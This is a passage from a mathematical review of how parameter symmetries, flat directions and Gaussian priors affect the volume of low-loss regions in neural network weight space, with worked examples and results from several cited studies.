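and for another slope u it is approximately 4δ ln(1/|u|) when δ is small. With δ = 0.01, the area is about 0.224 for slope 0 and about 0.028 for slope 0.5.

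The zero function has eight times the area, but both functions have λ = 1/2 because both solution sets are curves. The difference in area comes from the multiplicity m. The solutions for slope 0.5 form the two branches of a hyperbola, with m = 1. The solutions for slope 0 form the two axes, which cross at the origin, where the loss v²w² is unusually flat, so m = 2. The zero function's advantage grows only logarithmically as δ shrinks, reaching a factor of 21 at δ = $10^{-6}$.

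The result is very different if the neuron has ten uncorrelated inputs and ten incoming weights, each between −1 and 1. Setting v = 0 produces the zero function whatever the incoming weights are, so λ is still 1/2 for that function. Producing a particular non-zero function requires specific values for all ten weights once v is chosen, so its λ is 5. At δ = 0.01, the zero function has about $4 \times 10^{18}$ times the volume of a function that uses one input with slope 0.5.

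### Do simpler functions occupy more volume?

*The Role of Symmetry* uses this kind of freedom to explain why large networks generalize. Its argument has four steps:

1. Training data come from a simple function plus noise, and fitting the noise as well takes more neurons than the function alone.
2. In a network of fixed width, a function that needs fewer neurons leaves more of them spare, so a larger set of weight vectors computes it.
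3. The larger set has more volume around it.
4. Training is more likely to end where there is more volume.

The step from fewer neurons to a larger set is solid, as the table of families illustrates. For small enough tolerances the scaling law supports the step from there to volume. The paper's own evidence on volume is a bound on the chance that random initial weights already have a loss within ε of a perfect solution. For a network with one input and one output, adding a neuron to a layer of n multiplies this chance by at least

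$$0.156\, S\,(n+1)^2 \left(1 + \tfrac{1}{n}\right)^{n} \left(\frac{\varepsilon}{C}\right)^{1/4},$$

where S is the sum of the absolute outgoing weights in the solution and C limits the fourth-order growth of the loss. With S = 1 and ε/C = $10^{-4}$, the bound exceeds 1 from n = 5 onwards and is 4.9 at n = 10. But it compares the same function in two networks, whereas the argument needs two functions in the same network. At a fixed width, it also falls to zero as the tolerance shrinks.

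Buzaglo, Harel and colleagues (2024), in *How Uniform Random Weights Induce Non-uniform Bias*, proved something much closer to what the argument needs. They considered networks that sort inputs into two classes, with weights drawn uniformly from Q possible values, one of which is zero. Suppose a network with k inputs and d* hidden neurons, the teacher, produced the labels. A random network of width d, the student, computes the same function if d* of its neurons match the teacher's and the outgoing weights of the rest are zero. With one hidden layer and no biases, this fixes kd* + d weights, so its probability is at least

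$$Q^{-(k d^* + d)}.$$

With ten inputs, a student of width 100 and a teacher of width 2, matching the teacher fixes only 120 of the student's 1,100 weights. If Q = 256, then by the theorem about 13,500 examples are enough for a random student that fits them all to have a 95 per cent probability of misclassifying fewer than 5 per cent of new inputs. If matching the teacher fixed all 1,100 weights, the same formula would give about 122,000 examples.

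Buzaglo and colleagues bound the total share of the volume held by all the functions that fit the training data but generalize badly, and this share falls exponentially with the number of examples. This answers the objection that complicated functions could have more volume in total than simple ones, even if each has very little, because there are vastly more of them.

Another objection is that "simple" here means "needs few neurons", which isn't always what people mean by it. For example, a ReLU network can only approximate x², and needs many neurons to do so closely. The bound is also useless if no narrow network could have produced real data, and nothing guarantees that one could.

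The size of the advantage also depends on the cut-off. Suppose every weight in a tanh network can range from −R to R. Doubling R multiplies the volume available to a silent neuron's ten incoming weights by 1,024, but adds little volume for a function that needs that neuron. This changes the ratio of the two volumes at any given tolerance, but not the exponents. A Gaussian prior also favors some ways of splitting an outgoing weight between duplicate neurons over others (see "Making the volume finite with weight decay or a prior").

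The step from volume to training is the weakest. *The Role of Symmetry* presents its analysis as being about which minima exist, not which ones gradient descent reaches, and Buzaglo and colleagues' theorem is about random sampling. Pakman and colleagues found that gradient descent did better than random sampling, so volume can't be the whole explanation even where the first three steps hold.

### Hidden symmetries of ReLU networks

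Deeper ReLU networks have redundancies that no list of spare neurons covers. Grigsby, Lindsey and colleagues (2022), in *Functional Dimension of Feedforward ReLU Neural Networks*, give a small example with one input, two hidden neurons, and a ReLU on the output as well:

$$F(x) = \max\bigl(e \max(ax + b, 0) + f \max(cx + d, 0) + g,\; 0\bigr).$$

If d is negative and the other six parameters are positive, five independent numbers describe the graph: the positions of its two bends, two slopes and a height. There are seven parameters, so two directions are free, one for each hidden neuron's rescaling. If instead a, b, d, e and g are negative and c and f are positive, the input to the output ReLU is negative wherever the first hidden neuron is active. The output there is zero, so the neuron has no effect on the function. The function has only one bend and one slope, which leaves five directions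 free. At regular points λ is 5/2 for the first function and 1 for the second, although both networks have the same architecture and the same rescaling group.

The number of independent ways in which small weight changes can alter the function is the functional dimension. Where it falls below the maximum that rescaling allows, the network has extra flat directions, or hidden symmetries. Grigsby, Lindsey and Rolnick (2023), in *Hidden Symmetries of ReLU Networks*, list four causes:

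- A neuron in a later layer never fires. It receives only non-negative inputs, so it stays off if its weights and bias are all negative.
- Two neurons in neighbouring layers are never active together, so the weight between them has no effect.
- A later ReLU returns zero over a whole stretch of inputs and erases the detail that earlier layers built there, as in the example.
- The values reaching a neuron all lie in a flat subspace, so the neuron's weights can rotate about that subspace without changing its output.

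They estimated the functional dimension of 5,000 randomly initialized networks for each architecture, with as many inputs as neurons per layer. With four layers of weights, 25, 48 and 66 per cent of the networks of width 5, 10 and 15 reached the maximum functional dimension. With six layers, only 1, 3 and 5 per cent did. Narrow, deep networks therefore usually have hidden symmetries before training. They left for later work the question of how functional dimension changes during training, but conjectured that low functional dimension is associated with both flatness and simple functions. This would extend the simplicity argument beyond spare neurons.

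The redundancies are fully understood for networks with a single hidden layer. Because max(z, 0) = (|z| + z)/2, each neuron contributes a linear function plus a V-shaped function centred on the boundary where the neuron switches on. *Parameter Symmetries Determine Representational Geometry in Overparameterized Nonlinear Networks* (Theiss, Saxe and colleagues, 2026) uses this to give an exact test of whether two weight vectors are equivalent under the known redundancies. Each neuron's outgoing weight is multiplied by the length of its incoming weights (bias included), and the products are added up over the neurons that share a boundary. The weight vectors are equivalent if and only if these totals agree at every boundary and the remaining linear functions are the same. Rescaling a neuron leaves its product unchanged, duplicate neurons count towards the same total because they share a boundary,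 and silent neurons contribute zero.

The test also allows the incoming weights and bias of a neuron to be reversed in some cases. This leaves the neuron's V-shape alone and changes only its linear part, so several neurons can be reversed together if their linear parts compensate for each other. In an example by Ramakrishnan, three neurons have incoming weights (1, 1), (−1, 0) and (0, −1), which sum to zero, and outgoing weights of 1. Reversing all three and lowering the output bias from −6 to −10 gives the same function. The example contradicts a lemma in the *Hidden Symmetries* paper whose conditions were meant to rule out everything except permutation and rescaling. Ramakrishnan proves that this reversal is the only other redundancy besides permutation, rescaling, silent neurons, duplicates and neurons with a constant output. The reversal requires an exact relation among the weights, and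 a typical weight vector of a shallow network has only permutations and rescalings. *The Symmetries of Three-Layer ReLU Networks* (2026) extends the classification to deeper networks.

### Flat directions that depend on the data

The training loss depends only on the outputs for the training examples, so many more directions can be flat. With n examples and d outputs per example, at most nd independent combinations of weight changes affect these outputs to first order. Fan and colleagues trained their network of roughly 235,000 weights on 60 images with ten classes, so at most 600 independent combinations could affect the outputs to first order.

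Some of these flat directions are easy to see, such as the weights attached to always-blank pixels, along which Scherlis and Belrose found neighbourhoods that extend to infinity. Dead ReLU neurons, which never fire on the training data, also create flat directions. Small changes to a dead neuron's incoming weights have no effect, and its outgoing weights can take any value.

Lanzillotta and Hofmann (2026) searched for such freedom systematically in *Flat oceans*. A flat ocean is a convex region of weight space in which the outputs on a given dataset stay constant, exactly or within a tolerance. Their main network has three hidden layers of 128 ReLU neurons, trained on 60,000 handwritten digits, and they measured its outputs on 10,000 of these. Changing a layer's weights only along combinations of inputs that never occur in the data leaves the outputs exactly the same, however large the change.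 Such changes made up little of the freedom in the deeper hidden layers. Neurons that fire on only some images accounted for roughly 76 to 91 per cent of it in the second hidden layer and about a third to two thirds in the third. Such a neuron's incoming weights can change in directions that don't affect its value on those images, as long as the change doesn't switch the neuron on for others. Much of the remaining freedom in the third layer came from changes to the layer's values that don't affect the output for any image.

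In the second hidden layer, the directions that leave the outputs unchanged to first order made up 6.7 per cent of the layer's parameters at width 32 and 87.9 per cent at width 256. When Lanzillotta and Hofmann doubled the set of images with new ones, 93.8 to 99.0 per cent of these flat directions in the hidden layers remained, so most of them do not depend on the particular sample. At least 90 per cent of random directions within the flat subspace were safe up to a distance of 0.316 in the fully connected networks and up to 1 in late stages of convolutional networks. Both distances are at least a hundred times those for generic directions. This is strong evidence that the flatness extends well beyond the neighbourhood the Hessian describes, but it does not show where the flat regions end.

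The number of flat directions varies between training runs. In three networks of width 64 that differed only in their random seed, the flat subspace had 4,088 dimensions on average, with a standard deviation of 477. If each flat direction lowered λ by one half, a difference of 477 dimensions would change the volume by a factor of $10^{954}$ at ε = $10^{-4}$. This figure is only illustrative, because the scaling law may not apply at that tolerance, but no symmetry factor shared by all networks of the same architecture could account for such a difference.

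Networks trained on all 60,000 images also had larger flat subspaces than networks trained on only 1,000, when both were measured on those 1,000 images. Fan and colleagues, however, had found that more data gave regions of smaller volume. The two results are compatible because a region can have more flat directions and still be narrower in the others. The number of flat directions is therefore a poor substitute for volume.

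The loss can also be flat in directions that change the network's outputs. Cross-entropy, the usual loss for classification, is the average of $\ln(1 + e^{-yf})$ when there are two classes, with labels y = ±1 and a network score f. If the network classifies every training example correctly, all the products yf are positive, and multiplying the last layer's weights by any c > 1 lowers the loss. The loss therefore has no minimum, and the low-loss region extends forever in this direction. With more than two classes, adding the same amount to every class's score also leaves the loss unchanged.

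### What stays infinite without rescaling

We can remove the rescaling symmetry by scaling each hidden neuron's vector of incoming weights and bias to length 1 and multiplying its outgoing weights by the vector's original length. Several of these flat directions still make the volume infinite.

A dead neuron makes the volume infinite because its outgoing weights can take any value. So does almost any spare ReLU neuron with a bias. When its outgoing weights are zero, its incoming weights and bias can change freely until the neuron is dead on all the training data, and then its outgoing weights can grow without limit. The same is true of a duplicate neuron once its outgoing weights have been added to those of its copy and set to zero. This takes the argument that simpler functions occupy larger regions to an extreme, since a function with a neuron to spare has an infinite region, while one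 that needs every neuron may have a finite one.

A last hidden layer with more neurons than there are training examples has the same effect. Fan and colleagues trained on 60 images with 128 neurons in the last hidden layer. Each output therefore had at least 68 free directions among its last-layer weights, for every nearby setting of the earlier layers, and the full low-loss region had infinite volume. Cross-entropy on correctly classified data also gives an infinite volume, because scaling up the last-layer weights of every network in a small ball stretches the ball without taking it out of the low-loss region. Shifting all class scores by the same amount is another source of infinite volume, but fixing the last-layer weights of one class at zero removes it.

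Whether blank inputs make the volume infinite depends on which weights we fix the size of. If we fix the length of the incoming weights, the weight on a blank pixel is limited, and as it takes up more of that length, the other weights have to be more precise. With one hidden layer, one output and at least two inputs that vary, the volume from this source is finite. If we fix the size of the outgoing weights instead, the weight on the blank pixel can take any value and the volume is infinite.

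## Making the volume finite with weight decay or a prior

Even with rescaling removed, dead neurons, surplus weights and the cross-entropy loss can still give a low-loss region infinite volume. A prior removes all of these infinities because its density integrates to 1 over weight space, so no region can have a prior mass above 1. But a region's mass depends on its location as well as its size, and the prior's scale determines how much each matters. In the one-neuron example, changing that scale can make the function u = 1 anything from barely more probable than u = 2 to a hundred billion times more probable.

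### The prior and its matching penalty

The usual prior draws each of the N weights independently from a Gaussian centred on zero with standard deviation s. Its density is

$$\rho(\theta) = (2\pi s^2)^{-N/2}\, e^{-\|\theta\|^2/2s^2}.$$

The negative logarithm of the posterior density is then the total loss plus $\|\theta\|^2/2s^2$, up to a constant. Weight decay adds a penalty of the same form. If the loss is an average over n examples and the penalty is $\frac{\lambda}{2}\|\theta\|^2$, the two match when

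$$\lambda = \frac{1}{n s^2}.$$

For example, a weight decay of 0.0002 with 60,000 examples corresponds to s = 0.29.

A weight that has no effect on the loss, such as one attached to a blank pixel, contributes a factor of exactly 1 to the prior mass, because the Gaussian integrates to 1 over all its values. At the other extreme, a region that is small in every direction has a mass of about its volume V times the density at its centre. The ratio of two such masses is

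$$\frac{V_1}{V_2}\; e^{(\|\theta_2\|^2 - \|\theta_1\|^2)/2s^2}.$$

A solution with larger weights therefore needs a larger region to reach the same mass, and s determines how much larger.

Kobialka, Sommer and colleagues (2026) note in *On the Interplay of Priors and Overparametrization in Bayesian Neural Network Posteriors* that a prior that treats all points on an orbit alike would be the principled choice if only the network's function mattered. For a pair of weights w and v that can be rescaled against each other, they give a density proportional to 1/(wv), which doesn't change when w doubles and v halves. This prior is improper, meaning its total mass is infinite, and it also gives infinite mass to the band around every slope.

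Any prior with finite total mass must weight some points of a rescaling orbit more heavily than others. Suppose instead that a prior gave a small box B and each of its rescaled images the same positive mass. The construction that Dinh and colleagues used for layers of equal size produces infinitely many separate images, so their masses would add up to infinity.

### The least norm on an orbit

In the one-neuron example, write $w = \sqrt{u}\,e^{t}$ and $v = \sqrt{u}\,e^{-t}$. The slope u picks the hyperbola and t gives the position along it. The squared norm is

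$$w^2 + v^2 = 2u \cosh 2t,$$

which has a single minimum of 2u at t = 0, where w = v. The penalty there is λu. So although weight decay penalizes the squares of the weights, the cheapest way of producing a slope costs an amount proportional to the slope itself.

The same happens for any ReLU neuron. If its incoming weights have length $p$ and its outgoing weights have length $q$, rescaling by $a$ changes their total squared norm to $a^2p^2 + q^2/a^2$. This is smallest when both rescaled lengths equal $\sqrt{pq}$. Kobialka and colleagues show that if two adjacent layers have different penalty constants $\lambda_1$ and $\lambda_2$, the penalty is smallest when the ratio of the first layer's norm to the second's is $\sqrt{\lambda_2/\lambda_1}$.

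In a deeper network, balancing one neuron changes the weights of its neighbours. Laurent, Aldea and Franchi (2024), in *A Symmetry-Aware Exploration of Bayesian Neural Network Posteriors*, nevertheless proved that each rescaling orbit has exactly one point of least norm. Their argument, which leaves out the biases, starts by writing the factor of neuron i as $e^{t_i}$. A weight W from neuron j to neuron i then becomes $We^{t_i - t_j}$, and the squared norm is

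$$\sum W^2 e^{2(t_i - t_j)},$$

with t = 0 for inputs and outputs. Every term is convex in the t's. If each hidden neuron has at least one non-zero weight on either side, the sum is strictly convex and grows without limit in every direction, so it has one minimum. It follows, as Laurent and colleagues point out, that a trained network anywhere else on its orbit has infinitely many equivalents with a lower penalized loss.

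### Adding up the prior along the orbit

The least norm gives the prior density at one point of the orbit, but the mass depends on all of them. In the coordinates u and t, areas are easy to compute because $dw\,dv = du\,dt$. The raw area of the band around slope u is therefore 2δ times the length of the t axis, which is infinite. With the Gaussian prior, points far along the axis count for less, and the density at slope u is

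$$p(u) = \frac{1}{2\pi s^2}\int_{-\infty}^{\infty} e^{-(u/s^2)\cosh 2t}\,dt = \frac{K_0(u/s^2)}{2\pi s^2}.$$

Here $K_0$ is a modified Bessel function, which this integral can define. A narrow band of half-width δ has finite mass 2δp(u).

For large z, $K_0(z)$ is close to $\sqrt{\pi/2z}\;e^{-z}$. When s² is small compared with u, this gives

$$p(u) \approx \frac{1}{2\pi s^2}\; e^{-u/s^2}\, \sqrt{\frac{\pi s^2}{2u}}.$$

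The exponential is the least-norm penalty, and the square root is the length of the range of t where the prior density stays close to its peak. Between u = 1 and u = 2, the exponential changes by a factor of $e^{1/s^2}$ and the square root by a factor of √2.

The √2 is also the ratio of the two bands' widths at their closest points to the origin. The prior covers about the same ordinary length of both hyperbolas, $s\sqrt{\pi}$, so only the widths differ. A tight prior thus combines the local comparison of flatness with a penalty on the norm.

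| s | Mass at u = 1 relative to u = 2 | Part due to least norm | Remaining factor |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 1.0 × 10¹¹ | 7.2 × 10¹⁰ | 1.41 |
| 0.5 | 76 | 55 | 1.40 |
| 1 | 3.7 | 2.7 | 1.36 |
| 2 | 1.67 | 1.28 | 1.30 |
| 10 | 1.17 | 1.01 | 1.16 |
| 100 | 1.08 | 1.00 | 1.08 |

The volume is larger for u = 1 in every row, so the choice of s doesn't change the order of these two functions, but it almost entirely determines the size of the advantage. A claim such as "this solution has 76 times the volume of that one" therefore needs a reason for the choice of s ("What symmetry does to description lengths, PAC-Bayes bounds and Bayesian evidence" discusses setting s from data).

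A very broad prior doesn't avoid the choice. For small z, $K_0(z)$ is close to ln(1.12/z), so a broad Gaussian gives the same ratio as the growing box with side R = 1.06s. The ratio again slowly approaches 1, as it would for any two positive slopes.

A uniform prior, which confines each weight to a hard box between −R and R, gives different mass ratios from a Gaussian with the same standard deviation s. The two standard deviations match when $R = \sqrt{3}\,s$. The mass ratio is then ln(3s²)/ln(1.5s²), which is 2.7 at s = 1 and 1.14 at s = 10, compared with 3.7 and 1.17 for the Gaussian. At s = 0.5 the box contains no slope above 0.75, so both functions have zero mass and the ratio is undefined. The prior has the same density everywhere inside the box, so the norm of the weights matters only in determining whether they fit inside it.

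With k inputs, where the vector u = vw determines the function, the same integral gives a density proportional to

$$|u|^{-(k-1)/2}\, K_{(k-1)/2}\!\left(|u|/s^2\right).$$

For ten inputs, a function with |u| = 1 has about 4,600 times the mass density of one with |u| = 2 at s = 0.5, about 630 times at s = 1, and 512 times for a very broad prior. Limiting the length of w also gave 512. Limiting v from below gave a ratio of 1, but no Gaussian centred on zero comes near that, because it limits large weights and does not limit small ones. With the Gaussian, the density depends only on the length of u, which removes the dependence on direction that the hard box introduced.

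If the two layers have different standard deviations $s_w$ and $s_v$, the balance point moves along the orbit and $s^2$ in the formulas becomes $s_w s_v$. With one hidden layer, the comparison between functions therefore depends only on this product, so the way the prior divides its scale between the layers doesn't make the comparison more arbitrary.

One can also use weight decay without a prior, by measuring the raw volume of the region where the penalized loss stays within ε of its minimum. The penalty closes the band at both ends. For small λ and ε the region in the one-neuron example is nearly an ellipse, with area

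$$\frac{\pi\varepsilon}{\sqrt{2m\lambda u}},$$

where m is again the average of x². The ratio is now √2 for every λ. Each region starts from its own minimum, so the higher penalty at u = 2 drops out and only the local widths remain. At s = 0.5, the same preference for small weights therefore gives a ratio of 76 as a prior and 1.4 as a penalty.

### Trained networks stay off the least-norm point

These calculations would be easier to apply if training with weight decay ended at the least-norm point of each orbit. Laurent, Aldea and Franchi tested whether it does, as part of a study of how symmetries shape the distribution of trained weights.

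They describe this distribution as a mixture. Every trained network is a reordered and rescaled copy of a reference network in which every neuron has unit norm and the neurons stand in a fixed order. All orderings have the same probability, because random initialization and gradient descent both treat the neurons of a layer alike. The rescaling factors have unequal probabilities, because both the initialization and the penalty distinguish between them. The distribution in their proof is the one that training produces from random starts, which need not be the exact Bayesian posterior. As a small demonstration, they trained 10,000 networks with two hidden neurons on two well-separated classes. A plot of the two outgoing weights showed scattered clusters with a mirror image. Normalizing the neurons drew the scattered points together, and sorting the neurons removed the mirror image.

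For the main test, Laurent and colleagues used OptuNet, a ReLU network with 392 weights that classifies handwritten digits, trained with a weight decay of 0.0002. They found the least-norm equivalent of each trained network by convex optimization. None of the trained networks had reached this minimum, and the excess in squared norm was not negligible. They attribute this to the penalty's pull along the orbit being weaker than the noise in stochastic gradient descent. The pull is weak near the balance point, where making w 10 per cent larger than v raises the squared norm by less than half a per cent.

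The length of training may matter just as much. Because the loss L doesn't change along an orbit, $w\,\partial L/\partial w = v\,\partial L/\partial v$. Small gradient steps on the loss therefore leave the imbalance w² − v² unchanged, and only weight decay shrinks it, multiplying it by about 1 − 2ηλ per step at learning rate η. OptuNet was trained for 60 epochs in batches of 64, with a learning rate that started at 0.04 and halved twice. Without momentum, and even without noise, these settings would leave a fraction $e^{-0.45}$, or 0.64, of the initial imbalance.

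Weights drawn from the Gaussian prior with s = 1, given that their slope is 1, have on average 1.43 times the minimum squared norm, so the excess norm isn't evidence that training departs from the prior. But the excess does affect measurements made around a trained weight vector, because part of any difference between two networks may come from their initial imbalance. Moving both networks to their minimum-norm points before measuring removes this part.

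At those points, the largest weights in the layers with few parameters were larger than before, but not unreasonably large. The researchers found the same shortfall in ResNet-18 on CIFAR-100, where batch normalization lets the least-norm weights become extremely small.

### Balanced layers and duplicate neurons

Kobialka and colleagues studied the Bayesian posterior itself, combining theory with large numbers of posterior samples. For ReLU networks without biases and with the same s throughout, they proved that any two adjacent layers satisfy

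$$\mathbb{E}\,\|W_l\|^2 - \mathbb{E}\,\|W_{l+1}\|^2 = s^2\,(d_l - d_{l+1}),$$

where $W_l$ holds the $d_l$ weights of layer l and the averages are over the posterior.

There is a short way to see why. The integral of the prior density times $e^{-L}$ over weight space has a fixed value. Substituting $aW_l$ and $W_{l+1}/a$ for the two layers can't change this value, and it leaves L alone. It brings in a factor of $a^{d_l - d_{l+1}}$ from the stretching of volume and changes the exponent of the prior to

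$$-\frac{a^2\|W_l\|^2 + \|W_{l+1}\|^2/a^2}{2s^2} - \dots$$

Since the result is the same for every a, its derivative at a = 1 is zero, and that is the equation above.

At the least-norm point, adjacent layers have equal norms, but in the posterior the layer with more weights has the larger norm on average. Scaling up the larger layer lowers the prior density but increases the volume, and the posterior average reflects both effects. In the network with 784 inputs, 100 hidden neurons and 10 outputs, the squared norms of the two layers differ on average by 77,400 s². Most of the mass of a low-loss region may therefore lie far from its least-norm point. The equation holds for any training data, so this kind of balance does not indicate how well a solution generalizes. Networks with biases followed the pattern less closely in Kobialka and colleagues' samples, mainly in the first and last layers.

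A prior also limits how duplicate neurons can divide the original neuron's output, which raw volume leaves unrestricted. Suppose k neurons replace one balanced neuron with weights ω, and copy j has weights $\sqrt{\rho_j}\,\omega$, where the nonnegative shares $\rho_j$ add up to 1. Its incoming and outgoing weights both shrink by $\sqrt{\rho_j}$, so it produces a share $\rho_j$ of the original neuron's output and has the same share of its squared norm. All such splits compute the same function and have the same penalty. If the copies keep identical incoming weights, an even split of the outgoing weights has the smallest norm, but rescaling each copy until it is balanced removes this preference. Splits in which copies partly cancel each other have a larger penalty. For example, if one copy produces 1.5 times the original output and the other produces −0.5 times, the smallest possible squared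 norm doubles.

Kobialka and colleagues find that the shares follow a Dirichlet distribution, a standard distribution for fractions that sum to 1. On the surface of least-norm solutions, its parameter is 1/2, which favours uneven splits. In a thin neighbourhood around that surface, they give the parameter as (p + 1)/2 for a neuron with p inputs, which favours even splits if p is larger than 1. With two copies and ten inputs, the standard deviation of a share is 0.35 on the surface and 0.14 in the neighbourhood.

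The second result depends on how one measures nearness. The proof lets the neighbourhood around each copy widen in proportion to the copy's size, but the paper defines the neighbourhood by a fixed distance. A thin neighbourhood of constant width would give a parameter of 1/2 again. The Bessel formula supports 1/2 in the simplest case, where two neurons have one positive input and slopes $u_1 + u_2 = u$. A tight prior then gives a density proportional to $e^{-u/s^2}/\sqrt{u_1u_2}$, which is the Dirichlet distribution with parameter 1/2.

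Spare neurons also change how strongly the prior favours one function over another. Kobialka and colleagues give the example of a linear network with one input and M hidden neurons, whose slope is the sum of M products. Its least-norm solutions for slope u form a sphere of radius proportional to $\sqrt{u}$ in M dimensions, so a steeper slope has more of them, which partly offsets the penalty on its larger norm. At s = 1, the density at slope 1 is 3.7 times the density at slope 2 with one neuron, 2.7 times with two, 1.22 times with ten and 1.02 times with a hundred. The preference therefore depends on the network's width as well as on s, unless s shrinks as the network grows.

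### Measuring prior mass in real networks

Scherlis and Belrose encountered infinite raw volumes in practice, even though they count only weight vectors visible in a straight line from the original network's weights. They measure the change in a network's outputs by the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, which compares its predicted probabilities with those of the original network. In a 4,810-weight network that classified small images of digits, the weights attached to unused pixels had no effect on this divergence. A single such weight makes the raw volume infinite, and they report that there are often many.

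They therefore replaced a region's raw volume with its probability mass under the Gaussian distribution used to initialize the network's weights. This mass is always finite, and it is the probability of drawing a similar network before any training. The Gaussian is also a natural prior if one thinks of training as Bayesian inference. They note that a uniform distribution is the other common choice for initial weights. With a uniform prior over a box, the mass of a region inside the box depends only on its volume, whereas with a Gaussian it also depends on the region's distance from the origin.

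Scherlis and Belrose estimate the mass by measuring how far the neighbourhood extends in random directions, sampling flatter directions more often. Their estimates tend to be too low because few random directions meet the longest parts of the neighbourhood. They say it is unclear how close the estimates are to the true mass.

The estimated probability of one in $10^{360{,}000{,}000}$ for Pythia 31M is for an average divergence below 0.01 nats (a nat is about 1.44 bits) on 20 text sequences. This is about 39 bits per weight, more than the 32 bits a computer typically uses to store a number. That seems like more than is needed to specify a weight to a useful precision. The probability estimate may be too low, or the trained weights may lie so far out in the initialization Gaussian that their distance from the origin accounts for many of the bits.

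This ambiguity also affects their comparison of good and bad solutions. They trained two image classifiers of 3.4 million weights on CIFAR-10 and "poisoned" one by also training it to do badly on a separate set of images. Both fitted the training data, but the poisoned network generalized worse and ended with the smaller mass. Its mass was the larger of the two for much of training, then fell below the other's around step 30,000, when the losses on the validation images and the separate set also diverged strongly. The smaller final mass is what the volume hypothesis predicts, but under a Gaussian it can come from a narrower region, larger weights or both. Only a narrower region would support the hypothesis in its original form.

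The neighbourhood covers only part of the orbit, so its mass can still change under rescaling. In the one-neuron example, the areas measured around (1, 1) and (3, 1/3) are equal, but at s = 1 the prior density is 35 times higher at the first point than at the second. A prior therefore makes the local measurement finite, but the result still depends on which weights represent the function. Only the mass of the whole region, or a measurement at an agreed point of the orbit, avoids this dependence.

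### Free directions and the scale of the prior

The prior has most influence along directions that the data don't constrain. If the loss has curvature h in some direction, the bowl approximation gives the posterior a variance of

$$\frac{1}{h + 1/s^2}$$

in that direction. Where h is zero the variance is s², the same as before training. Kobialka and colleagues call the resulting resemblance between posterior and prior "prior conformity". In networks with four hidden layers, from which they drew up to ten million samples, the weights of the middle layers were distributed much like the Gaussian prior. This doesn't mean that the data had left those weights alone, since the samples still showed intricate correlations between weights. A single weight can look free when only certain combinations of weights are.

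The same approximation shows how free directions enter the volume. For a solution near the origin, each direction multiplies the prior-weighted volume by

$$\frac{1}{\sqrt{1 + h s^2}}.$$

A free direction contributes a factor of 1 for every s. A tightly constrained direction contributes a factor of about $1/(s\sqrt{h})$, which halves when s doubles. If two solutions have the same number of constrained directions, the factors of s cancel in the ratio of their volumes, and the ratio depends on s only through the difference in norm. If one solution has more free directions, its volume grows relative to the other's each time s doubles.

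In real networks, the number of free directions can differ by hundreds. Lanzillotta and Hofmann found a standard deviation of 477 across random seeds. With a difference of that size, doubling s changes the mass ratio by a factor of about $10^{143}$.

Values of s drawn from common practice can differ by a factor of nearly six. For a ReLU neuron with 784 inputs, a standard initialization rule gives weights a standard deviation of 0.05, while OptuNet's weight decay, with 60,000 training images, corresponds to 0.29. Either value could serve as the prior's standard deviation for a network trained on handwritten digits.

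## Dividing out the symmetries and choosing one representative per function

A prior makes the volume of a low-loss region finite, but the result depends on the size of the weights as well as the region. Another approach is to divide out the symmetries, which turns each orbit into a single point in a quotient space. The weights (1, 1) and (10, 0.1) are then one solution and can't have different widths. The difficulty is measuring volume in that space. Raw volume carries over without any choice when the symmetries are permutations, but only in special cases when they are rescalings.

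### Where the quotient space is smooth

A group acts freely if every symmetry except the identity moves every weight vector. It acts properly if, for any closed and bounded set of weight vectors, only a bounded range of symmetries can move one point of the set to another. If an action is free and proper, the quotient is a smooth space with no edges or corners. Its dimension is the number of weights minus the number of continuous directions of symmetry, so the quotient for Fan and colleagues' network has 384 fewer dimensions than the weight space.

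The action can fail to be free or proper. Swapping two identical neurons leaves the weights unchanged, so the action isn't free there. For two neurons with one weight each, the quotient is the half-plane $w_1 \le w_2$, and the points with identical neurons form its edge. Rescaling isn't free either where a neuron's weights are all zero, because it leaves them unchanged. If only the incoming or only the outgoing weights are zero, the action is still free but no longer proper. For any $\varepsilon > 0$, the points $(1, \varepsilon)$ and $(\varepsilon, 1)$ lie on the same orbit, a hyperbola. As $\varepsilon$ shrinks to zero, they approach $(1, 0)$ and $(0, 1)$, which lie on different orbits. These two orbits are distinct points in the quotient, but every neighborhood of one overlaps every neighborhood of the other.

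For networks with one hidden layer of tanh neurons, *Irreducible shallow tanh neural networks are a manifold* (Bioli, Gonnella and colleagues, 2026) excludes every weight vector in which a neuron's incoming weights (bias aside) or outgoing weights are all zero, or in which two neurons' incoming weights and biases agree up to sign. Permutations and sign flips act freely and properly on the remaining weight vectors, and two of these vectors compute the same function only if they lie on the same orbit, so the quotient has exactly one point per function.

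Bioli and colleagues also prove that if a sequence of networks approaches one of these functions over a whole region of input space, the weights in the sequence stay bounded. The weight vectors within a small enough error of such a function therefore have finite raw volume. For a tanh network with a silent neuron, the volume is infinite because the neuron's incoming weights can take any values while its outgoing weight varies within a fixed small range. The guarantee also requires an error measured over a region of inputs, so it doesn't apply to a loss on finitely many training examples.

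Dong and Cheng (2026), in *Quotient Geometry, Effective Curvature, and Implicit Bias in Simple Shallow Neural Networks*, treat networks with one hidden layer that also have the rescaling symmetry. They keep only the weight vectors at which every small change that preserves the function to first order is along the orbit. This excludes silent neurons and neurons that coincide up to rescaling. Their theorem requires slightly less than a free action. In general, this could leave folds in the quotient, but here only coincident neurons would cause them, and those are already excluded. They describe the full quotient, with the excluded points put back, as pieces of different dimension fitted together. This description assumes that the action is proper everywhere, which fails if the weight space includes a neuron whose weights are all zero, because every rescaling leaves that neuron fixed.

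Trained networks can end up at the excluded weight vectors, even though these vectors have zero volume. Many of the neurons that Şimşek and colleagues examined in trained networks were silent or duplicates. The smooth part of the quotient may therefore leave out the solutions we want to measure.

### Permutations: divide by n! or sort

Reordering neurons preserves distances, so a small ball around a weight vector with distinct neurons keeps its size and shape in the quotient. The volume of a set in the quotient is the raw volume of all its copies divided by n!. Sorting gives the same volume, for instance by keeping only the weight vectors whose neurons are in ascending order of their first incoming weight. In the tanh example with solutions at (1, −2) and (−2, 1), the rule $w_1 < w_2$ keeps only the second.

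The quotient also corrects for regions that contain several permuted copies of a solution. If low-loss paths join all n! copies into one region, the quotient divides that region's volume by n!, while a region with a single copy keeps its full volume. This removes the advantage, up to a factor of n!, that a function with a spare neuron has in comparisons of connected regions in weight space.

Sorting gives the right volume but distorts distances. Suppose two neurons have first incoming weights of 0.50 and 0.51. A small change can reverse their order, which swaps all their other weights in the sorted vector and makes it jump. Sorting therefore splits a region that contains both orders into separate pieces, and a method that measures only the piece around the solution misses the rest. Matching the neurons of two networks to each other avoids the jump, but the resulting order applies only to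 that pair of networks.

### Rescaling: raw volume per unit of orbit

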